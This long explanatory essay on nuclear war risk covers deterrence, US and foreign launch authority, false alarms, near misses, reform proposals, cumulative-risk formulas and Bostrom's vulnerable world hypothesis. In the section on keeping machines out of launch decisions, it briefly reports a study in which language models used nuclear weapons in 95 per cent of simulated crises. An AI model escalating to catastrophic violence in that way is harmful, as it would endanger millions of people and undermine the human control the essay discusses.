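| Small usefulness | Ukrainian forces were too spread out, and Russia claims the land | Fallout could reach the attacker's own people, and both claim Kashmir |
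| Luck | Russia's retreat never became a collapse | No strike or false report set off a nuclear response |

All four explanations fit easily, which is a reason not to trust any of them much. Some details do help distinguish between them, though.

In Ukraine, the threat of nuclear retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because Ukraine had no bomb and the United States had no treaty obligation to defend it. Russia still had to consider that Washington might respond with a large conventional attack on its forces. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy pointed instead to the taboo against using nuclear weapons, arguing that the Kremlin would lose broad support at home if it broke it. The evidence for this is thin. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians and found that support for nuclear use against NATO countries had stayed stable after the invasion, according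 to Peace Research Center Prague's *New publication*. That is reassuring about the effect of Putin's threats, but stable opinion may not be strong enough to stop a government. *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026) repeats older experiments with 13,200 people in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India, and should give a better idea of whether the taboo has weakened elsewhere.

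The Kashmir fighting is a problem for Waltz's argument. Nuclear weapons may have kept the war short, but they didn't prevent two nuclear states from bombing each other, and India escalated further than it had in 2019. Some theorists expect such fighting because, if both sides believe that neither will risk nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a small conventional one. Pakistan, which has the weaker army, has tried to compensate with short-range, low-yield nuclear weapons that it could more plausibly use on a battlefield. The threat works only if India thinks Pakistan might really use them, so Pakistan makes deterrence more credible by making nuclear war easier to start.

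Public opinion in India and Pakistan would do little to stop a leader from using nuclear weapons. In early 2023, pollsters described an escalating fight over Kashmir to 2,000 Pakistanis and 4,155 Indians. Some participants were told that the other side had bombed a military base with conventional weapons, and were asked to choose a conventional, low-yield nuclear or high-yield nuclear reply. Among those who remembered the scenario correctly, about half the Pakistanis and roughly 70 per cent of the Indians chose a nuclear reply, although the enemy could have retaliated in kind. The nuclear share was probably higher because participants could not choose to do nothing, and because the conventional and low-yield replies would have killed the same number of people.

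## How few people or errors could start a nuclear war?

Deterrence works on governments, but individual people launch the missiles, acting on information from satellites, radars and computers. In the United States, one person, the president, can order the use of the entire arsenal. Everyone else in the chain of command is there to carry out the order, and most of them can't tell whether it is justified.

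### A launch order in the United States

This presidential power, known as sole authority, began as a restraint on the military. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the written order to bomb Hiroshima did not come from President Truman. A general drafted it, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Truman took control of any further use of the bomb in August 1945, and the National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948. Later in the Cold War, the need for speed became another reason to leave the decision to one person.

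An order in reply to an attack would go roughly like this:

1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD (the joint American and Canadian warning command), to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the Pentagon's command centre.
2. Officers judge whether the attack is real. Radars can confirm it about 10 minutes after launch. They track the missile itself instead of its heat, so the same fault is unlikely to fool both kinds of sensor.
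3. If the officers are confident enough, they open an emergency conference call and add more and more senior people, the president last. In a massive surprise attack they would bring in the president straight away.
4. The president hears the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of prepared strikes. The president can pick one, ask for a new one, or wait.
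5. The president gives a code from a card, the "biscuit". It proves who is speaking and doesn't unlock any weapon.
6. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which includes the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.
7. Launch crews compare the message with codes in their safes, unlock the missiles and fire. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can call them back.

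A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Because other steps also take time, the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service.

From step 6 onwards, at least two people have to act together. A submarine launch reportedly takes four. These rules prevent a launch without an order, but they do little to stop a launch on a bad order. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews' votes are enough to launch all 50, so three crews, or six of the ten officers, could refuse without preventing the launch. Even if each crew had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch 81 per cent of the time.

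### Could anyone stop a president?

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. In the second case, the president calls the command centre to ask for a nuclear strike when no missiles are incoming, so there is no hurry. Robert Kehler, a general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the officers would ask what was going on and call in senior advisers. Military law obliges them to refuse an illegal order. Kehler thought it implausible that they would simply comply, though he conceded it was possible. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

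Very few people are in a position to refuse a launch order. The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know whether an attack was under way, but a crew in an underground bunker would know only that the codes matched.

Worried officials have twice improvised a check on the president's power to order a nuclear strike. In 1974 James Schlesinger, President Richard Nixon's defense secretary, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, asked commanders to call him if Trump gave such an order. Neither man had the legal power to block a nuclear order, and lower-ranking officers had no duty to follow these instructions.

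Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war. War makes it much easier to argue that a strike is lawful. In Weaver's example, an attack that kills 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. The officers who would have to accept or reject that argument are not lawyers and might have only minutes to decide. The human check is therefore weakest during a crisis, when a president is most likely to want to use nuclear weapons.

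### How other countries divide the decision

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the launch procedures of all nine nuclear states. It distinguishes authority, the legal right to order a launch, from ability, the physical means to carry one out. One leader usually has the authority, but carrying out the order takes several people much lower in the chain of command.

| State | Who can order use | Who else takes part | If the leader is dead or out of reach |
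|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the order | Prime minister; the Perimeter system as a last resort |
| Britain | Prime minister | One military and one civilian official authenticate the order | Secret deputies; letters to submarine commanders |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff reportedly adds a code; a separate chain checks the order | President of the Senate; secret emergency arrangements |
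| China | Central Military Commission, probably its chairman alone | Missiles and warheads may need separate orders | No known procedure |
| India | Prime minister, with a council of ministers | National security adviser probably authenticates the order | An alternate command authority |
| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister | The committee seeks consensus, but a majority is enough | Foreign minister, then other civilians |

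Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described a Soviet arrangement in which the president and the defence minister each sent a code and the chief of the General Staff added a third. If Russia still works that way, ordering a launch takes three people there, compared with one in the United States. But nobody outside Russia knows whether the minister and the chief could really refuse.

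Control over nuclear weapons seems to be becoming more concentrated in China and Pakistan. Lewis and Tertrais thought Chinese decisions might be fairly collective, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a "Chairman Responsibility System" that gives launch authority to Xi Jinping alone. Pakistan amended its constitution in late 2025. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, now also heads all the armed forces and has full command over the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). A new commander for nuclear forces reports through the army, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). South Asian Voices reports that the reform also abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had a seat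 on the committee that decides on nuclear use. A civilian still chairs the committee, but a single chain of command under one general can now carry out its decisions, or perhaps act without them.

### Weapons that must always work and never misfire

Feaver calls the underlying conflict the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the right person orders it, because an enemy who expected it to fail might attack, but it should never work otherwise. Most measures that help meet one of these requirements make the other harder to meet.

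The two-person rule makes a wrongful launch less likely but increases the chance that a genuine order will fail. Suppose that each officer has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly turning a key and a 1 per cent chance of failing to turn it when a genuine order comes. If the launch needs two officers who act independently, the chance of a wrongful launch falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance that a genuine order fails rises to about 2 per cent. Spare crews, as in the American missile squadrons, reduce the chance that a genuine order fails, but they also make refusal less effective. Some countries apply the rule by requiring two keys or two halves of a code, while others require an official to watch and verify each step, or separate orders for missiles and warheads.

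Electronic locks, called permissive action links in the United States, keep a warhead from arming until someone enters a code. They protect against thieves and disobedient officers, but they would also disarm the country if an attack killed everyone who knew the code. The United States, Russia, France and Pakistan use such locks. British submarines don't, and the Ministry of Defence has argued that locks would add nothing because a launch already requires so many people on board to act together. A British crew could therefore launch on its own if enough of its members cooperated.

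Governments can also pre-delegate the authority to launch, so that killing the leader doesn't prevent retaliation. During the Cold War, the Royal Air Force's Strike Command had standing permission to retaliate if Britain had suffered a nuclear attack and it could not reach any political leader. Today each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, to be opened if the government no longer exists. Past options included telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, or to use their own judgement. A prime minister who chose the last option would leave the decision to a naval officer who might know very little about what had happened.

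The Soviet Union developed Perimeter in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill its leaders before they could respond. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the system can be used only after someone in authority has switched it on, sensors have confirmed nuclear explosions on Russian soil, and all contact with the political and military leaders has been lost. A few officers in a deep bunker can then fire rockets that, as they fly, broadcast launch orders to the missile forces. Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version, the "Dead Hand", but never built it.

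Perimeter puts many millions of lives in the hands of a few junior people, which made Blair uneasy. But a leader who trusts the system to retaliate after his death has less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. North Korea may have gone further. Under its 2022 law on nuclear forces, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, though nobody outside the country knows whether it has built any machinery to do this.

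### Accidents with real weapons

Some of the best-known close calls involved the weapons themselves. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One bomb's parachute opened, and the fall set off most of the steps that would have armed it in a deliberate attack. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" stopped the sequence. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such components, wrote that this one simple switch had stood between the country and a catastrophe, and that an electrical fault could have bypassed it. Other engineers accept these facts but find them reassuring, because the switch was there for exactly this purpose and it worked.

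During the Cuban missile crisis, the weak point was communication. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew, overheated and out of contact with Moscow, had not received the American notice explaining that the charges were signals. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, calmed him. Historians dispute how close this came to a launch. Other Soviet submariners doubted Orlov's story, and Arkhipov himself placed the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it. Accounts also differ on whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent to launch.

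In the most recent case, on 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to admit the mistake. It first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan tracked it but chose not to fire back. If it had hit a crowded town during the fighting of May 2025, the Pakistani government would have found it much harder to believe the launch was an accident.

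### False alarms

Warning systems produce errors far more often than weapons do. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a US Senate report, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conference calls that officers held about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about one every four days. Four alarms reached the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the last, which would have included the president.

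On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a missile off the coast of Oregon. The warning reached Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, at four in the morning. He later called the experience "chilling" and said it had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

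On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and two other command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched what officers would expect from an attempt to destroy command centres, bombers and missiles. Test software that simulated an attack had got into the live system, and engineers never managed to reproduce the error. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The alarm ended when officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

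The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane in the Pacific took off. Officers realised within minutes that something was wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers changed erratically, and the command posts' displays showed different attacks.

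During one of these alarms, Odom rang Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at about 3 a.m. and told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The June date looks more likely, because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip would have produced.

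The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when relations with Washington were very bad. A new satellite system reported first one and then four more American missiles. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors the warning was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for the radars too, so the many accounts that say he saved the world probably overstate his role. His report still mattered because it kept a frightened leadership from having to decide whether to launch.

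On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off northern Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, and the alarm ended when trackers saw the rocket heading away from Russia. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA analyst, considered this one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Sceptics point out that there was no political crisis and that a single missile would have been an odd surprise attack. Lewis and Tertrais also describe the briefcase as a communication device that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch.

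### Are the accidents built in?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought the system as a whole had worked, in the sense that people had noticed the machines' mistake. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, similarly told Carter that he expected more false alarms but trusted "human safeguards" to catch them.

Scott Sagan, the Stanford political scientist behind several of the surveys on nuclear use, disagreed in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in organisations whose parts affect one another in unforeseen ways and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Sagan added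 that organisations learn badly from near misses, because blaming a faulty chip is less embarrassing than admitting a flaw in the design.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit this description well. The June 1980 messages were a safety measure, sent only to check that the lines were working, yet they carried the false warning. After the first June alarm, engineers changed the program to recognise the error, but according to a declassified memorandum in the National Security Archive, the change didn't immediately catch the next one. In November 1979, the system automatically passed the false attack warning to command centres in three countries, as its designers had intended.

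But none of these errors led to war, because officers could compare NORAD's messages with the satellites and radars, which the fault had not affected. Sagan replies that the circumstances were favorable. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one appeared to threaten North America. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown missiles too.

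Tension would also have made the alarms more dangerous. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, officers might put the chance of a real attack at one in a million. If the alarm sounds, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it is false. In a severe crisis, they might put the chance at 1 in 100, and the same alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. A second, independent sensor that showed nothing would still expose the error if officers had time to check it.

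The record therefore supports Sagan's account of how errors arise, but also his opponents' view that a single error could not easily start a war. Starting one would probably take a false alarm, a crisis that made the alarm believable, and a leader who felt unable to wait. It is much harder to estimate how likely that combination is in any one year.

### Proposals to slow the decision down

Some reformers want to change who decides on a nuclear first strike. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill in January 2025 that would require Congress to approve any first strike. Another bill, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defense secretary to certify that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Under both bills, the president could still order retaliation alone. Knight-Boyle objects that lawyers could argue at length over what counts as a first strike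 once a war has begun, and that certification would in practice give an unelected official a veto over an elected president.

A later article, *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), suggests a milder rule. Time permitting, the president would have to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. None of them could block the order, so the rule wouldn't stop a president who went ahead against their advice. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take countries less seriously when launch decisions are collective. This weakens the main argument for sole authority in a first strike, where the president isn't racing against incoming missiles.

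None of this has become law. The Congressional Research Service also lists bills to adopt a no-first-use policy and to require notifying Congress before a strike, but it finds no legal barrier to first use apart from the laws of armed conflict. Dumbacher reports in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that few members of Congress have signed on to such bills, and thinks they are unlikely to advance.

Other reformers want to give the president more time. Land-based missiles can't move, so a president who waits might lose them. This creates pressure to launch on warning, before the attack lands. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina propose taking the missiles off alert and giving up the option to launch on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run all the time and often break when crews restart them. Weaver also argues that if both sides took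 their missiles off alert, each might race to ready its own first in a crisis, and the side that succeeded would have a reason to strike.

A different idea is to "decide under attack": the president orders retaliation but delays it until a set hour, so that a false alarm would become obvious before any missile left. Dumbacher expects the military to resist this because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies. Launching on warning remains an option for now, but no president has to use it, because US submarines would survive an attack on the missile fields. The Biden administration stated in 2022 that the country didn't need to rely on launching under attack.

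### Keeping machines out of the decision

Governments have found it easier to agree that a computer should not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should make the decision. The American defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. Russia is not a party to the 2022 pledge or the 2024 agreement, and neither includes any means of inspection.

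AI Frontiers' article argues that these promises were easy because no leader would want to give up such a decision. A King's College London study that got a lot of attention in February 2026 found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, but no government has proposed giving a language model that power. The article puts more emphasis on the risk that AI used elsewhere will lead people to decide badly, for example through faked images or false intelligence. Dumbacher likewise sees the main danger in wrong information reaching the command system. She expects AI to enter early warning, intelligence and planning first, and says good data for training a warning system are hard to get because nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack.

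Both also worry about hypersonic gliders, which steer on their way to the target. AI Frontiers' article says these gliders could cut the time for a decision to less than 10 minutes. This may be overstated for gliders that ride on large rockets, because infrared satellites would still detect the launch. But commanders would lose the ability to predict the target, and some of the time for confirming the attack by radar.

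The pledges of human control cover only the final decision. They would still be met if a president had eight minutes to approve a strike because software had mistaken a cloud for a missile. In 1983 Petrov could doubt the computer because he knew the satellites were new and could check the warning against radar. An officer who receives one combined assessment from an AI system may have nothing to compare it with, unless the designers also show the readings from each sensor.

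## How does the danger grow with more actors and more years?

A false alarm is very unlikely to start a nuclear war on any given day, but the risk accumulates because more than one country runs warning systems, and they run every day. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this to flying. A traveller with a 1 per cent chance of a long delay on each flight has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one long delay in 100 flights.

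### The formula

Suppose that each of n actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any one year. The chance that one actor gets through one year without doing so is 1 − p. For all of them to get through T years, this has to happen n × T times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

| Actors (n) | Annual risk from each (p) | Years (T) | Average number of catastrophes (npT) | Chance of at least one |
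|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 80 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 63% |

Nine governments, each ten times as careful as the single actor in the top row, are together nearly as dangerous as that actor. A million people, almost all of them harmless, are more dangerous still, even over a single year. When p is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the product npT, so halving the number of actors reduces it about as much as making every actor twice as careful.

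The formula has no term for the number or strength of the careful actors. They can help only by keeping n small or by lowering p, for example through deterrence or better safeguards.

### What independence and constant risk leave out

The formula assumes that each actor's risk is independent of the others', but real governments react to the same events. In the extreme case, anything that drove one of the nine governments to catastrophe would drive all of them to it at the same moment. The chance of catastrophe over 80 years would then fall from 51 to 8 per cent, because the combined risk from all nine would be the same as the risk from one.

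New actors can also change the risk from existing ones. A tenth nuclear state would raise the total by about a ninth if nothing else changed. But wars happen between states, and nine states form 36 pairs while ten form 45, a quarter more. Who the new state is matters more than the increase in number, because most pairs, such as Britain and France, add practically nothing, while one new pair of enemies could add a lot. Waltz would instead expect p to fall as more states become too dangerous to attack.

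Actors are difficult to count because one state can contain more than one potential actor. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases, though the briefcases alone may not have been enough for a launch.

The formula also assumes constant risk, but the risk comes in bursts. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13 per cent of that time. Bursts change the total risk over 80 years only slightly if p is the right long-run average.

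The long-run danger depends heavily on whether the annual risk falls. At a constant 1 per cent a year, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is only about 18 per cent. People who argue that nuclear war is inevitable in the long run assume that nobody will keep getting better at preventing it.

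Finally, nobody knows p, the annual chance of a catastrophe. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe over 80 years is 43 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if p were known to be 1 per cent. The chance is lower because a p of 0.1 per cent would leave a good chance of avoiding catastrophe for all 80 years.

### Easy nukes

Nuclear weapons have few owners because fissile material is hard to get. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines a world where physics turned out differently and Leo Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear chain reaction with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

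In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would want to keep his discovery secret, but other physicists would probably make it too. They would stop publishing only if he told them why, and each explanation would spread the secret further. If he convinced the US government, it could close every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why and some would work it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after the first few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, countries would break up into factions that fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build them any more.

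*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000, so the energy in a bomb is not what makes it expensive.

Bostrom uses the story to introduce the "vulnerable world hypothesis". It holds that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

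- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Actors have a wide range of motives. Many mostly pursue their own interests, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, the would-be destroyers of civilisation.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

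### Hundreds of bombs or one release

If hydrogen bombs were easy to make at home, the danger would be that hundreds of people would each destroy one city, without needing a common plan. One person still could not destroy civilisation, Bostrom points out, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities without being caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause such destruction and could not be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people.

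Bostrom argues that a more destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. In his "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive that. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people working for a year produce a germ that kills billions after a single release. He expects civilisation would then last only a few years.

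Suppose that attackers act independently, and that civilisation collapses in one case after a single release of a germ and in the other after 100 attackers have each destroyed a city. The risk of collapse adds up differently in the two cases.

| Average number of attackers | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | practically 0 |
| 50 | practically 100% | practically 0 |
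| 100 | practically 100% | 51% |
| 200 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

If there are 200 bombers on average, police who stop three quarters of them save civilisation, though about 50 cities are still lost. Stopping three quarters of 200 germ attacks achieves nothing, because one successful attack is enough to destroy civilisation. "Easy nukes" is therefore closer to the sum rule, under which every prevented attack helps, while "bio-doom" is a true weakest-link case.

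This is also why Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help much. He guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone. Over such a wide range, halving the number of attackers prevents catastrophe only in the few cases where there would otherwise have been just enough of them to cause it.

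In the extreme case, a catastrophe needs no hostile actor. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't, and the first test confirmed this. But scientists predicted that the Bravo test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the earlier calculation had contained a similar mistake, well-meaning people would have destroyed everything with one bomb.

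### How long would a civilisation last?

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used essentially the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives as such capabilities spread. He was also trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the annual chance that any one of them does it. The model ends with the first attempt, which always succeeds. The chance of surviving y years is then

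(1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he searched a database of medical papers and found nearly 1.6 million names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, with about 180,000 of them on five or more. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but thinks a few inventions could quickly raise E to 10,000. If hospitals one day employ a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients, E could reach a million.

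| Able to end civilisation (E) | Annual chance for each (P) | Median survival | Time until the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035% | 1,000 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 700 years | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 700 years | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 7 years | 5 weeks |

These figures keep E constant. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, a median of 700 years shrinks to about 135.

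The model is much more useful for showing how careful people would have to become than for forecasting. If the number of capable actors rises from two to a million, each has to be 500,000 times less likely to attack to keep the danger the same. But the predicted survival time could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because P is a guess and someone who has written papers on genetics isn't necessarily able to end civilisation.

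Sotos argues that differences between actors make the outlook worse, because one person who is certain to attack is enough to cause the disaster. This is right when the average P is known. Uncertainty about a P that all actors share instead lowers the estimated risk, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 55 to 43 per cent. Sotos treats defences as reducing E, but expects vaccines and drugs to arrive too late against a new germ.

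### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective work. Changing people's motives can't work where a single remaining attacker is enough to cause disaster. That leaves extremely effective policing of individuals and a global authority strong enough to control states.

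He illustrates such policing with a deliberately disturbing example, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output in total.

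One reason for global governance is that a single state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone. Another is that policing citizens does not stop governments from attacking one another. It might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. A global authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled, send inspectors, and perhaps keep a few weapons itself in case anyone cheated.

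The obvious danger is tyranny. Bostrom concedes that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He largely sets these dangers aside because they are well known, and he doesn't claim that his remedies would be good overall. The need for speed makes the problem worse. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so he suggests that the system may have to be built in advance and kept on standby. Whoever took power later could then use it.

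The cumulative formula also applies to the remedy. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance over 80 years would be 55 per cent. Bostrom suggests reducing this risk by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. That would help only as long as the bodies stayed independent.

The economist Robin Hanson raises other doubts in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He says he has never seen a data series showing that individuals or small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large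 support teams. Hanson adds that extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy ("bad cases make bad law"), especially if people imagine only those that call for more government.

Hanson's point about data is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is already approaching "easy nukes", but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns discoveries nobody has made yet. A chart of bomb damage drawn in 1930 would have given no warning of Hiroshima. Nielsen makes a related point against the argument that easy nukes must be impossible because nature would already have produced them by accident. Natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, at random, while a scientist who understands the physics can work out which ones to try.

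Most of the danger from real nuclear weapons depends on how likely each of the nine governments that have them is to use them, so watching eight billion people would be misdirected.

### Zero wartime uses in 81 years

If the annual risk of nuclear use in war has been constant since 1945, the highest value that fits the clean record at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6 per cent

If the risk were 3.7 per cent a year or more, 81 clean years would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. But we can't use the record to tell much lower risks apart. A risk of 1 per cent a year would have produced 81 clean years 44 per cent of the time, and a risk of 0.01 per cent would have done so 99 per cent of the time.

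The record may also mislead because only survivors can examine it. If 1,000 Earths each had a 3 per cent annual chance of a war that kills everyone, about 85 would be left after 81 years. At 0.1 per cent, about 920 would be left. However large the risk, historians on the surviving Earths would report that no such war had ever happened.

People disagree about how much to discount the record for this, but the problem applies fully only to wars that leave nobody to keep records. A bomb on a battlefield or a single city would leave billions of witnesses, and so would most of the famine scenarios. The 3.6 per cent limit is therefore reasonable for limited nuclear use, but less reliable for the worst wars.

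### Learning from near misses

Because there has been no nuclear war to study, Hellman studies events that went part of the way to one. His example is the Concorde airliner. It had no fatal accidents before July 2000, so by that measure it was perfectly safe. But its tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one failure in ten punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that month, a tyre burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft went down. Engineers could have seen the danger from the earlier tyre failures.

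He compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss. Deterrence has held every year so far, but it nearly failed in 1962. American officials who wanted to invade Cuba didn't know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against the landing. This became known only in 1992.

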